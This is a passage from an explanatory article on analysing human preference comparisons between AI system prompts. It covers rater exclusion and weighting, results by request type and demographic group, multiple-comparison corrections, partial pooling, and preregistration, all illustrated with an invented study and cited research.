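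Ghafouri and colleagues also treat variation within a theme as a sign of unstable preferences, but some of it probably comes from careful reading. A rater who scores a request for a self-harm method at 95 and a question about prevention at 5 has drawn a sensible distinction, but looks inconsistent and has a lower average than a rater who scores every request about self-harm at 90. The paper found no separate cluster of bad annotators, and it leaves open whether filtering produces better models.

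The 18.6% figure is a reason for caution when comparing prompts, but it isn't a forecast, because pairwise judgments don't depend on where each person sets the boundary of "harmful". A consistency filter will still favour the new prompt if raters who like the baseline are less consistent, perhaps because they find the pairs closer.

### Alternatives to dropping people

The simplest alternative is to keep every rater. If careless judgments favour neither condition, the estimate will be too small but will point in the right direction. Aronow and colleagues recommend keeping everyone in experiments in general, because the result then has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on who passed a check. This is a good default when few raters are careless. It fails when careless raters favour one condition, for example by clicking on the longer output, and it can hide a real preference on a platform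 where most answers are careless.

A team can also keep everyone and correct for the dilution if it can estimate the share of attentive people. Nakamura and Imai propose a method that needs three pass-or-fail checks. These have eight possible patterns of results, and because the patterns' frequencies must add up to 100%, only seven of the frequencies are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the share of people who are attentive, and the chance of passing each check for attentive and for inattentive people. If mistakes on different checks are unrelated within each group, the seven frequencies determine the seven unknowns.

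This method would be very imprecise with 60 raters, and it needs varied checks. If two checks both depend on reading small print, a careful person with poor eyesight may fail both, and the method will count some such people as inattentive. Dividing by the estimated share also doesn't strengthen the evidence of a difference. In the invented study, the clustered interval runs from about −0.2 to 16.9 points. Dividing by 0.9 would widen it to −0.2 to 18.8, which still includes zero.

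Weighting raters is a softer form of exclusion. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality *q* between 0 and 1. With probability *q* the rater judges as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and otherwise flips a coin. If *p* is the chance that an attentive rater chooses the new prompt, a rater of quality *q* chooses it with probability

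*qp* + (1 − *q*)/2 = 1/2 + *q*(*p* − 1/2).

This applies the dilution formula to each rater separately. The model estimates *p* and every rater's *q* together, so it gives more weight to raters whose choices match its predictions.

Weighting raters by quality can help a lot when there are many items and some poor raters. In a test with 28 image-compression systems and unscreened raters, the weighted method picked the same best system as the official ranking in 61.4% of resampled data sets, compared with 23.6% for a similar model without rater quality. With screened raters, the figures were 99.9% and 98.9%, so weighting had little room to improve the result. Even with unscreened raters, weighting barely improved agreement with the official ranking as a whole. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the study that produced these data.

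With only two prompts, the model can't separate quality from preference. A rater who chooses the new prompt 60% of the time could be fully attentive in a population where *p* is 60%, or attentive a third of the time in one where *p* is 80%. The model also can't represent a careful rater who prefers the baseline. Without prior assumptions, the best fit to the ten raters above gives the four dissenters a *q* of zero and puts B's win rate at 80% or more, which is circular in the same way as the filter. Because the model raises *q* when a rater agrees with its predictions, estimated quality would correlate strongly with agreement even if the low scorers simply had different tastes. This weakens the support that Aczel and colleagues draw from a correlation of 0.72 between estimated quality and agreement with the final ranking among unscreened raters. A team that wants to weight raters should base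 the weights on attention checks, which don't depend on which prompt people preferred.

Checks placed before the task avoid one of the problems that Mathur identifies, because the outputs in the study can't affect whether a rater passes. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* (2023) recommends a "mock vignette" for survey experiments, in which everyone reads the same practice passage and answers factual questions about it before the experiment begins. A preference study could show a practice pair and ask what one of the outputs advised. This would still exclude phone users who find the practice pair hard to read. It also can't detect a rater who stops reading after the tenth pair, so a long task needs later checks too.

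Finally, the team can keep everyone and report the result by level of attention. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, a replication of an experiment on sharing news headlines, did this instead of excluding people who failed its three checks. With the six random clickers assumed earlier, the expected net preference in the invented study would be 9.2 points among raters with no mistakes, 7.8 among those with one and 0.7 among those with two or three. Dilution would produce this kind of decline towards zero. If the raters with the most mistakes clearly preferred the baseline, they would be expressing a preference or following a habit, such as choosing the shorter output, and the team would need to find out which before excluding them.

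Fewer than five raters would fall into that last group, so its figure would be very imprecise, and the team shouldn't conclude much from a small difference from zero. The team could still publish both the 8.3 points for all 60 raters and the 9.0 points after excluding those with two or more mistakes. In this example the two figures are so close that the choice of rule wouldn't affect a decision about the prompt.

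## Reading results by prompt type and rater group

The 8.3-point lead in the invented study is an average over all requests and raters, so the new prompt could be much better for one kind of request or person and worse for another. A subgroup that a study reports separately is called a *stratum*. Suppose that 50 of the 100 requests ask for facts, such as the capital of Australia, and 50 ask for advice, such as whether to take a job in another city. Suppose also that 30 of the 60 raters are under 40. Each rater judged ten requests of each type, and each request went to six raters from each age group. The standard errors below allow for clustering, using the correlations assumed earlier.

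| Stratum (invented study) | Wins, losses, ties | Net preference | Standard error, in points | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual requests | 170, 190, 240 | −3.3 points | 5.0 | −0.66 |
| Advice requests | 330, 210, 60 | +20.0 points | 6.0 | 3.31 |
| Raters under 40 | 270, 190, 140 | +13.3 points | 5.5 | 2.41 |
| Raters 40 and over | 230, 210, 160 | +3.3 points | 5.5 | 0.61 |

Both request types have 600 judgments, so their net preferences average to 8.3 points, the figure for the whole study. The decisive win rates, 47.2% on factual requests and 61.1% on advice, average to 54.2%, but the rate for the whole study is 55.6%. The difference arises because dropping ties leaves 360 factual judgments and 540 on advice, which gives advice 60% of the weight although it makes up half of the requests. (The 54.2% matches the half-vote score only by coincidence.) A team reporting a decisive win rate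 should calculate it for each type, then average the results with weights it has chosen.

### Splitting by request and splitting by rater

Every rater judged both types of request, so a rater who generally likes the new prompt raises both figures and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The main limit on this comparison is therefore the number of requests, 50 of each type. In the split by age, both groups read the same 100 pairs of outputs, so one terrible output affects both groups' figures. The main limit there is the number of people, 30 in each group.

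A gap between strata shows where the new prompt does better, but other differences between the strata could explain the gap, because prompt type and rater age are not randomly assigned. For example, advice requests may get longer answers, and younger raters may be more likely to use phones.

When raters write their own requests, the effects of rater group and prompt type are hard to separate. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and people born in 75 countries. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and women talked more about gender. The researchers give the example that if men asked more about aliens, and GPT-4 was poor on that subject, men would seem to dislike GPT-4 when they had only asked it harder questions. The invented study used a script to assign requests to avoid this problem.

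A prompt's language is a characteristic of both the prompt and the person who wrote it. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Chatbot Arena votes in 116 languages. Rankings fitted to one language at a time separated the 52 models far more sharply than a ranking fitted to all the votes, while splitting the votes by task made little difference. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking hides groups with consistent but conflicting preferences.

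Small samples may account for some of this. Some of the groups could have had as few as 50 votes, and if a model wins all of its few contests, its estimated Bradley–Terry strength is infinite unless the estimate is constrained. Random groups of votes produced much smaller gaps between models, which is good evidence of a real language effect if those groups were as small as the language groups. The data also don't identify voters, so one person could have cast most of the votes in a rare language.

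### Testing the difference itself

In the invented study, the new prompt's lead is significant among raters under 40 but not among older ones. Before reporting that the prompt works only for younger people, the team has to test the gap between the groups, which is 10.0 points with a standard error of 6.8. Its *z* is 1.48, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The gap between advice and factual requests is 23.3 points with a standard error of 7.1, so *z* is 3.30 and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 37 points.

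Both standard errors are smaller than adding the variances of the two strata would give, because the effects of the shared raters or requests partly cancel out. For request types, this assumes that each rater leans towards a prompt equally on facts and on advice. If that isn't true, the team should calculate each rater's gap between the two types and check how much it varies between raters.

Researchers often skip this test, even in published work. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed such an effect. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested females and males separately and treated a difference in *p*-values as a sex difference. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman shows that chance can produce large differences in *p*-values. A *p*-value of 0.005 looks like strong evidence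 and one of 0.2 looks like none, but they correspond to *z* values of 2.8 and 1.3. If the two estimates are equally precise, their difference has a *z* of only 1.1.

A non-significant gap between groups doesn't prove that they agree. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) had 57 people choose between AI answers with and without changes meant to reduce risks. Compared with native English speakers, people with a South Asian first language were 50% less likely to prefer the safer answers, and those in an "other" language group were 40% more likely. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers called the preference for safer answers "consistent" across diverse populations. But with so few people in each group, the results are compatible with both agreement and large differences.

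Rater groups can also appear to have the same preferences because the outputs don't differ in ways that would divide them. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, comparing them won't reveal this difference. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four replies from the models they tested included none expressing traditional values, or none expressing values centred on security. Outputs from one model under two system prompts may vary even less, so rater groups that agree on them may disagree on other outputs.

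### Why a gap needs a larger sample

With *N* independent judgments, each with variance *σ*², the overall net preference has variance *σ*²/*N*. If the team splits the judgments into two equal groups, the net preference in each group has variance 2*σ*²/*N*, and the gap between the groups has the sum of those variances, 4*σ*²/*N*. The standard error of the gap is therefore twice that of the overall net preference, so the team needs four times as many judgments to detect a gap as large as the overall effect with the same reliability.

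The invented study needed 1,135 independent judgments for a 90% chance of detecting its 8.3-point lead. Detecting an 8.3-point difference in the lead between two prompt types, such as 12.5 points on advice and 4.2 on facts, would take about 4,540. A difference half that size would take about 18,000, or 16 times the original number, hence the title of Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An *interaction* is a difference in an effect between groups.

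Under the correlations assumed for the invented study, detecting a gap between request types as large as the overall effect takes about 2.7 times as many judgments as detecting the overall effect itself, or some 9,300. Clustering makes this multiple smaller than it would be with independent judgments, because the same raters judge both request types and their individual leanings cancel out of the gap but not out of the overall result. The actual gap of 23.3 points is nearly three times the overall effect, so the study could detect it with 1,200 judgments.

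Small studies exaggerate the gaps they find. Gelman considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect. Such a study has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size, and the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

### Looking at many groups

HUMAINE recruited people in 22 demographic groups. If a team tested 22 independent groups at the 5% level when no real effect existed, each test would have a 5% chance of a false positive, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²², or 68%. HUMAINE's groups overlap, since one person can belong to an age group, an ethnic group and a political one, so the figure for its groups would differ.

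The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.23% for 22 tests, or a *z* of about 3.05. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even when groups overlap. The gap between advice and factual requests would still be significant at this threshold. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/22, the next with 5%/21 and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

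Those methods are strict because they limit the chance of even one false positive. A team choosing which groups to study further can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it flags. It finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is below 5% × *k*/22, then flags the results with the *k* smallest *p*-values. On average, no more than about one in 20 flagged results should be false positives.

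Counting significant results can also show whether any of the effects are real. Kirk and colleagues tested many possible links between people's identities and the topics they raised, using a 1% significance level. About 1% of the tests would be significant by chance, but 11% were, so at least some of the links are probably real.

Corrections have to include every comparison the team looked at, even those it didn't report. This is hard for strata that someone noticed only after seeing the results. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, mocks a researcher who gets a *p*-value of 0.14, splits the participants at the median of their fathers' ages and gets 0.048. If 22 groups all have the same true preference and equally precise estimates, the highest estimate will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. If the invented study's team noticed that the new prompt did badly on cooking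 questions, it could report this as a suspicion and then test it by collecting judgments on 50 new cooking questions.

### Pulling small groups towards the average

Instead of asking which groups pass a threshold, *partial pooling* moves every group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves the least certain estimates furthest. If *τ* is the typical size of real differences between groups and *s* is the standard error of a group's difference from the average, the group keeps this share of its observed difference:

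*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

In the invented study, each age group is 5 points from the average, with a standard error of 3.4. If real age differences are typically about 3 points, shrinking the estimates toward the average leaves 9/(9 + 11.4), or 44%, of each group's difference. The estimate falls from 13.3 to 10.5 points for younger raters and rises from 3.3 to 6.1 for older ones. A group with 26 judgments would have a standard error of about 17 points, and shrinking would leave 3% of its difference.

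That keeps the team from reacting to noise, but it can also make a small group with truly unusual preferences look average until the team recruits more of its members. The answer also depends on *τ*, which the team can't estimate from only two age groups. The team would have to borrow a value from other studies or show results for several values.

### Matching the people and requests that matter

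The invented study's overall result gives equal weight to factual requests and requests for advice. If the team drew its 100 requests at random from last month's log, the equal split estimates the mix of requests users make, and no adjustment is needed. If the team deliberately chose 50 of each, it has to weight each type by its share of real use, which is called *post-stratification*.

In HUMAINE, users sought information in 71.5% of conversations and personal advice in 10.5%. If the invented assistant's users sent factual and advice requests in that ratio, 12.8% of their requests would be for advice. The net preference would then be 0.872 × −3.3 + 0.128 × 20.0, or −0.3 points, with an interval of roughly −9 to 9. On these figures, the new prompt has a positive net preference only if more than one request in seven is for advice. The team could also use the new prompt only for advice requests,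 if its software can distinguish them from factual ones.

The same method works for raters but can give a few people a lot of weight. If only two of the 60 raters were over 70, while 20% of users were, each of the two would count as six people. The adjustment also assumes that people over 70 who take part in online studies have the same preferences as those who don't. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) draws panels that match a target population from PRISM's self-selected raters, but those panels can't include anyone who never signed up.

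### How HUMAINE compares groups

HUMAINE combines partial pooling with post-stratification. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes an extension of Davidson's model that gives each language model a baseline skill plus a bonus or penalty for each age, ethnic and political group. When someone compares models A and B, A's advantage is

(skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B)/√3.

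A rater's adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one for each of the rater's groups, divided by √3 to keep it on the same scale as a single group's adjustment. If a young Democrat prefers A, that could be because of age or politics. Fitting all raters at once helps separate the two, because the data also include older Democrats and young Republicans.

Each of the three characteristics has its own *τ*. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an account of the project's launch, compares *τ* to a volume control. If age groups differ consistently across the 28 models, *τ* for age rises and the age adjustments grow. If they don't, the adjustments shrink towards zero. The researchers then weight the adjustments by census shares. Because the model adds the three adjustments together, the researchers need only the share of each age, ethnic and political group, not the share of each combination, such as older Hispanic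 Republicans.

Adding the separate effects of age, politics and ethnicity assumes that age has the same effect in every political and ethnic group. The researchers checked this with tie rates. Interactions between age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation in the United States, but interactions between politics and ethnicity accounted for 50% in the United Kingdom. The British figure may be mostly noise, since one combination had only 26 observations. With a tie rate near 11%, the standard error for that combination is about 6 percentage points, and the largest departure from the simple sum anywhere in the British data was 8.5 points.

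The main finding is that model ranks varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Age was also the largest source of disagreement at launch, when ethnicity came ahead of politics. The gap between ethnicity at 1.3 and politics at 1.5 is probably too small to interpret.

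Raw win rates wouldn't support such comparisons, because HUMAINE's software paired closely matched models separately for each group. A model could do badly in one group just because it faced stronger opponents there. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that an analysis has to account for this kind of selection. HUMAINE's model does so partly by estimating every opponent's strength, but the problem doesn't arise in a study of two prompts.

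### How demographics can explain 1% and still move ranks

In June 2026, Prolific reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. The 1% figure is for how much people wrote in optional comments. The report also found almost no link between demographics and how people's answers on specific qualities fitted their overall choice. Neither result measures which model people chose, so both are compatible with the shifts in rank.

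Even if demographics explained only 1% of the variance in choices, they could still change a ranking. Suppose 55% of younger people prefer model A to model B, while 45% of older people do, and the two groups are the same size. Each group is 0.05 from the average of 0.5, so age accounts for a variance of 0.05², or 0.0025. The total variance of an evenly split yes-or-no choice is 0.25, so age explains 1% of it. Someone who guessed each person's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time. But the ranking reverses between the two groups, and with 1,000 people in each, the 10-point gap would be more than four standard errors.

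Leaderboards turn small differences in win rate into larger differences in rank. If each model beats the one below it 51% of the time, a model that improves from 50% to 55% against its neighbours will pass about five of them. Prolific explains its own results the same way. DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain, although a person's country only weakly predicts their vote.

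In the invented study, too, the type of request changes net preference by 23.3 points. That difference could affect which prompt the team uses, even though the type of request explains only 1.8% of the variance in individual judgments.

Rater groups can also differ greatly even when most of the variance comes from the items. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), people labelled tweets as sexist or not, and 92% of the variance came from the tweets. But the odds that annotators from Africa would call a tweet sexist were only 0.06 times those of the comparison group. If half of the comparison group called a tweet sexist, about 6% of African annotators would be expected to do so.

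How much of the variation in ratings people's characteristics explain depends on the task and on what researchers ask about them. In *iNews* (2025), the content of news posts explained 13.1% of the variance in how emotionally stirring people found them, and adding detailed personal information raised this to 28.6%. Individual habits also matter beyond group membership. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models predicted people's labels better from an identifier for each person than from demographic details, and that combining the two didn't improve on the identifier alone.

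### Groups made from the ratings themselves

Prolific thinks that "judgement style" explains disagreement better than demographics do. It sorted 48,864 decisive votes by how each rater's answers on four specific qualities compared with their overall choice. In about 42% of votes, called "sweeps", the rater preferred the overall winner on nearly every quality. In 41%, called "focuses", the rater preferred the winner on some qualities and judged the others to be ties. In the remaining votes, called "flips", the rater preferred the loser on at least one quality. Prolific also divides these groups by which qualities mattered, for example separating out votes won on style alone.

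For the pairs of models that people compared most often, a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, far more than between demographic groups. But this comparison is circular, because Prolific infers the style from the same answers that determine the winner. Suppose all raters have the same tastes, model A is always friendlier, model B is always more accurate, and raters choose between them by tossing a coin. Every vote for A would be classed as a vote for friendliness, and every vote for B as a vote for accuracy. A would then win every vote in the first group and none in the second, even though the raters all had the same tastes. Prolific acknowledges that a style describes a judgment instead of predicting it.

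There is better evidence that some of the pattern comes from the raters themselves. The 9,681 raters with at least two comparisons repeated a style 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. This could reflect a lasting way of weighing qualities or a habit of answering. Someone who clicks "Model A" for every quality produces a sweep every time, and so does someone who forms an overall impression and never considers the qualities separately.

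Prolific plans to measure people's psychology separately and test whether it predicts their style. The invented study's team could avoid the circularity without a new questionnaire. It could ask raters about accuracy and tone as well as their overall choice, and use each rater's first ten judgments to classify them as mainly concerned with accuracy or tone. It could then compare the two groups' net preferences on the last ten judgments. If the gap persisted in these judgments, which weren't used to form the groups, it would reflect a lasting difference between the raters.

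## What to fix before seeing the data

The invented study's team has to decide how to treat ties, whom to exclude and how to calculate uncertainty. It could drop the ties, split them evenly, fit the Rao–Kupper model or count every tie as a loss for the new prompt. It could keep every rater, or exclude those who fail one attention check, those who fail two, or those who answer too fast. It could calculate uncertainty by letting only the requests vary, only the raters, or both. That makes 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 possible analyses of the same 1,200 judgments, and splitting the results by request type or age would add more.

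Researchers can settle such choices in a *preregistration*, a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis that they file before seeing the outcome data. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) recommend preregistration for natural language processing in *Preregistering NLP research*, and describe websites, such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework, that timestamp each record. Researchers can keep the record private at first, but readers can check it only once it is public.

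In a *registered report*, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. A *pilot*, or small trial run, can help improve the instructions or the prompt, but its judgments should stay out of the final analysis. A private analysis plan can stop the team from fooling itself, but outsiders can't tell whether someone changed it later.

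### Why choosing afterwards raises the error rate

The 5% false positive rate of a significance test holds only if the team would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches significance makes a false positive more likely, just as testing many groups does.

If the two prompts are equally good, 48 independent tests would produce at least one false result about 91% of the time. The real figure is much lower, because all 48 analyses use the same judgments and mostly agree. But even one extra option matters. If the team can either keep all its raters or drop a random quarter of them, the two *z* values have a correlation of √0.75, or 0.87, and at least one of them passes 1.96 in about 7% of studies. Checking the result halfway through, and stopping if it is significant, raises the error rate to about 8%. (Both figures assume independent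 judgments.)

The team can make this mistake even if it runs only one analysis. Suppose it notices that a rater who preferred the baseline answered very fast, and excludes that rater. If an equally fast rater had preferred the new prompt, the team might not have checked the response times. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

Studies of language models also require choices about models and prompts. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull an estimate towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, five questions and several other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. In some versions, estimates moved away from the number, and in others they moved towards it more than people's estimates usually do. Some of this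 spread is probably real, because models and questions differ, but a researcher could have picked three models that showed the effect and presented them as proof that the effect was general.

Registering a method doesn't make it correct. If the invented study had registered an analysis that allowed only for variation among raters, the standard error would have been 3.48 points instead of 4.35, and the false positive rate would have been about 12%.

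### A specimen plan

The invented study's team could have registered the following plan before collecting any judgments. Each entry should be specific enough that two analysts working separately would carry it out the same way.

| Entry | Too vague | Wording to register |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new system prompt is better. | Net preference between the new system prompt and the baseline differs from zero. We expect it to favour the new prompt. |
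| Estimand | User preference. | The average score when a random user compares fresh outputs from the two conditions, for a random request that users sent the assistant in October 2026. The score is +1 if the user prefers the new condition, −1 if they prefer the baseline and 0 for a tie. |
| Prompts and model | Our current prompts and the latest model. | The attached file contains both prompts word for word and the dated model version. Both conditions use temperature 0.7 and a limit of 4,000 words. We generate all outputs on one day, alternating between conditions. |
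| Selection of outputs | Typical outputs. | A script draws 100 requests at random from the October log and saves the first output from each condition. Refusals and empty outputs stay in. Nobody on the team reads the outputs before rating ends. |
| Ties | We will handle ties appropriately. | A tie scores 0 and counts in the total number of judgments. If we ask tied raters which output they lean towards, their answers don't affect the primary result. |
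| Exclusions | We will remove low-quality raters. | We keep everyone who submits all 20 judgments, whatever their speed, tie rate or attention-check results. If someone stops early, a new rater judges the same 20 pairs in the same left/right positions, and we discard the first rater's judgments. |
| Primary test | A significance test that allows for clustering. | We divide net preference by its standard error. The squared standard error is the variance from averaging by request, plus the variance from averaging by rater, minus the variance that treats all judgments as independent. If this is smaller than either of the first two variances, we use the larger of those two. We claim a difference if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. |
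| Strata | We will look at different kinds of request. | Before we generate outputs, two colleagues separately label each request "factual" or "advice", and a third settles disagreements. We report the gap in net preference with a 95% interval. Every other breakdown, including age, is exploratory. |
| Sample size | About 1,000 judgments. | Sixty raters give 20 judgments each, with 12 for every request. Assuming 25% ties and correlations of 0.05 within raters and 0.10 within requests, we have a 90% chance of detecting a net preference of 14 points. |
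| Stopping rule | We will stop when we have enough data. | We stop at 1,200 judgments or at midnight UTC on January 31, 2027, whichever comes first. Nobody counts wins before then. If we fall short, we analyse the raters who finished and report the shortfall. |
| Sensitivity analyses | We will check that the result is robust. | We repeat the primary test without ties, then without raters who fail two or more of the three attention checks, then without either. A tie on a check counts as a failure. We report all three results, and none of them replaces the primary one. |

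The team would have learned from the sample-size entry that the study was too small to detect an 8.3-point preference reliably. They could then have recruited more raters and added requests, or accepted that they might miss a preference of that size.

The primary test needs a fallback because statistical methods sometimes fail on real data. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026), a paper on AI agents' memory, reports that a registered mixed-effects model failed to produce a stable answer in some earlier runs, so the researchers used their registered alternative. A team can find many of the places where its plan lacks a fallback by writing its analysis code early and running it on made-up judgments.

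The plan should also include the raters' instructions and a screenshot of the rating screen. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest a list of questions for human evaluations that covers what raters see, what training they get and whether they have a time limit. Changing any of these could alter the result even if the statistical analysis stays the same.

### What real studies fixed in advance

In the *PriorProof* study (Somani, 2026), an exclusion rule was added last. PriorProof is a program that scores how unusual a route a computer-checked mathematical proof takes. Four mathematicians compared 76 pairs of proofs, 12 of which appeared three times, and chose the proof with the less standard route in each pair.

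Somani first calculated the outcomes with all four raters. One rater then stood out for taking a median of about seven seconds per comparison, on material designed for 90 to 120 seconds of reading, and for agreeing weakly with the other human and automated judges. After asking the rater for an explanation, Somani devised a measure of how consistently each rater answered the repeated pairs and made it the official criterion for exclusion. The headline result uses the other three raters, whose majority agreed with the program on 53 of 76 pairs (69.7%).

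The exclusion was probably right, because seven seconds is too short to read two proofs. The official criterion, consistency on repeated pairs, is weaker evidence. The excluded rater gave the same answer all three times on four of the 12 repeated pairs, while the others did so on nine to 11. Someone choosing at random would do this on four or more pairs about 35% of the time, so the score is consistent with random clicking but doesn't prove it. The exclusion also removed the need to decide how to handle even splits, which are possible with four raters but not with three.

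Somani discloses this whole sequence and advises future studies to "preregister the exact exclusion rule". Disclosure lets readers judge the reasons for the exclusion, but they still can't know whether an equally fast rater who agreed with the program would have attracted the same scrutiny.

A paper can also report a preregistration without making clear which rules it covered. For *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues recruited 390 people to rate word analogies from 1 to 7. Each list of about 100 analogies included five obviously bad ones, which raters passed by answering 4 or lower. The researchers excluded the 13% who failed more than half of these checks. They had registered the study on AsPredicted, but the paper's description of the exclusions doesn't say whether the registration contained this threshold, so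 readers would have to check the AsPredicted record.

The threshold was also lenient. A rater choosing numbers at random would pass each check four times in seven, and would fail at least three of the five only 37% of the time. Registering the rule would have shown that the researchers hadn't adjusted it to suit the results, but most random raters would still have passed the screening.

Harfi and colleagues give more detail about the plan they registered for comparing replies with and without a rubric. The plan named the share of decisive judgments as the main result and specified an interval from resampling the items, a binomial test against 50%, and a breakdown by the automated judge's verdict on the baseline reply. It also made the 60-second limit a secondary analysis, so the higher figure from excluding the fast rater couldn't become the main result. However, the binomial test treats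 the 144 decisive judgments as independent even though they came from eight people, so its *p*-value of 2.6 × 10<sup>−13</sup> greatly overstates the evidence.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered four studies of the prompts and settings around unchanged language models. They scored answers against known correct ones instead of asking raters. They froze each plan before running the models on the data reserved for final tests, published when they froze it, and reported every planned outcome.

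In Xu and Chen's second study, a model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off scored 20.3% on questions about ageing. Two sets of prompts from an automatic search raised this to 54.0% and 54.5%. The registered tests compared those prompts with the 20.3% baseline, so they showed gains of about 34 percentage points, but always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%. Xu and Chen label the comparison with a constant answer descriptive because they hadn't registered it for that study. They registered it as a hypothesis for the third study, in which searched prompts beat a constant answer on one benchmark.

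### Does language research need this?

The main argument for preregistration is that it stops researchers from collecting data until they like the result or presenting a pattern they stumbled on as a prediction. Van Miltenburg and colleagues add that it takes little extra work, since a careful team has to make most of these decisions anyway. Vaccaro cites research finding that preregistered psychology studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who preregister may also study different questions.

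Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, worry that preregistration could discourage exploration. Much NLP research starts from curiosity about a model, without a hypothesis. If preregistration made papers easier to publish, supervisors might steer students towards questions with predictable answers. Researchers could also explore the data first and then register only a hypothesis it supported. And someone who has publicly predicted a result may become more determined to find it. Søgaard et al. would require preregistration only where mistakes have serious consequences, as in legal or medical applications.

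Part of this disagreement is about registered reports. Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers assess every plan, so their objections about reviewers' time don't apply to a short form on AsPredicted. Their point about exploring first is strongest for research on public benchmarks, where people may have seen the data years earlier. A preference study has a clearer starting point, because no judgments exist until the first rater begins. Van Miltenburg and colleagues suggest registering only the human evaluation when the rest of a project is hard to plan.

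A team can still explore the data after registering its analysis. It can label an unexpected pattern exploratory and register a new test of it, as Xu and Chen did with the constant answer. A second study takes time and money, so it is easier to justify for a prompt that affects drug doses than for one that changes the tone of birthday messages.

Vaccaro argues that registration matters even when experiments on models are cheap, because low cost makes it easier to search for a version that works and report only that one. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes as doubting the benefit of registration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. In a preference study, human judgments are expensive but trying out prompts is cheap, so most of the searching will happen before any raters start work. In the template, Vaccaro therefore asks researchers how many prompts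 they tried.

Suppose the invented study's team tried 15 system prompts in a pilot and registered the best one. This wouldn't raise the error rate of the final test if the requests, outputs and judgments were all new. Adding the pilot judgments to the final ones would raise it, because luck probably inflated the winning prompt's pilot score. Even with all new data, the team could learn little from a win for the best of 15 prompts about how well a typical prompt of that kind would do.

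### When the model changes or disappears

Companies can update a hosted model without changing its name, so a plan that gives only the name may not identify what the team tested. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version, the settings and the date of access, and keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs. Nobody can exactly repeat Somani's comparison with language models, because the records contain general model names but no dated versions or dates of use. Two runs with identical settings also gave different answers on 17 of 100 comparisons.

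A preference study can avoid most of this trouble by saving every output before rating begins. The company can then update or withdraw the model without affecting what raters read. If the model changes during generation, the team should discard all the outputs and regenerate both conditions on one version. The plan can name a substitute model for regenerating them.

Saving the outputs protects the study, but its result can still lose relevance. If the company withdraws the model a month later, no user will encounter that comparison again. The team can register a small repeat on the successor model, with the same prompts and a fresh sample of requests.

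### Reporting deviations

Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept changes to the plan if the final report states them and explains why they were necessary. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell AI-generated online discussions from human ones, reports two. The first hypothesis contained a typing error, which was clear from the accompanying explanation, and participants saw 504 different items instead of the planned 576. Readers can quickly see that neither is a reason to distrust the study.

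*What Is This Memory Useful For?* is a good model for a longer list. One table lists every registered analysis, where the researchers fixed it, and any recorded deviation, including a comparison they added later. Papers should also report rules that had no effect. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the researchers registered an exclusion for anyone who finished in under four minutes, and that nobody finished that quickly. Without that sentence, a reader who found the rule in the registration might wonder whether the researchers had ignored it.

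The most important detail is whether the researchers had seen the results when they made the change. Suppose that the invented study's team learns after the analysis that one rater used a chatbot for all 20 judgments, which gave the new prompt 14 wins, four losses and two ties. It could write:

"We planned to keep every rater who finished. After we saw the results, one rater told us that a chatbot had made all their choices. Net preference is 8.3 points with this rater, as planned, and 7.6 points without them."

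Readers can then see that the change was small and went against the new prompt. If the two figures had led to different conclusions, the registered one should have remained the main result, with the problem stated beside it.

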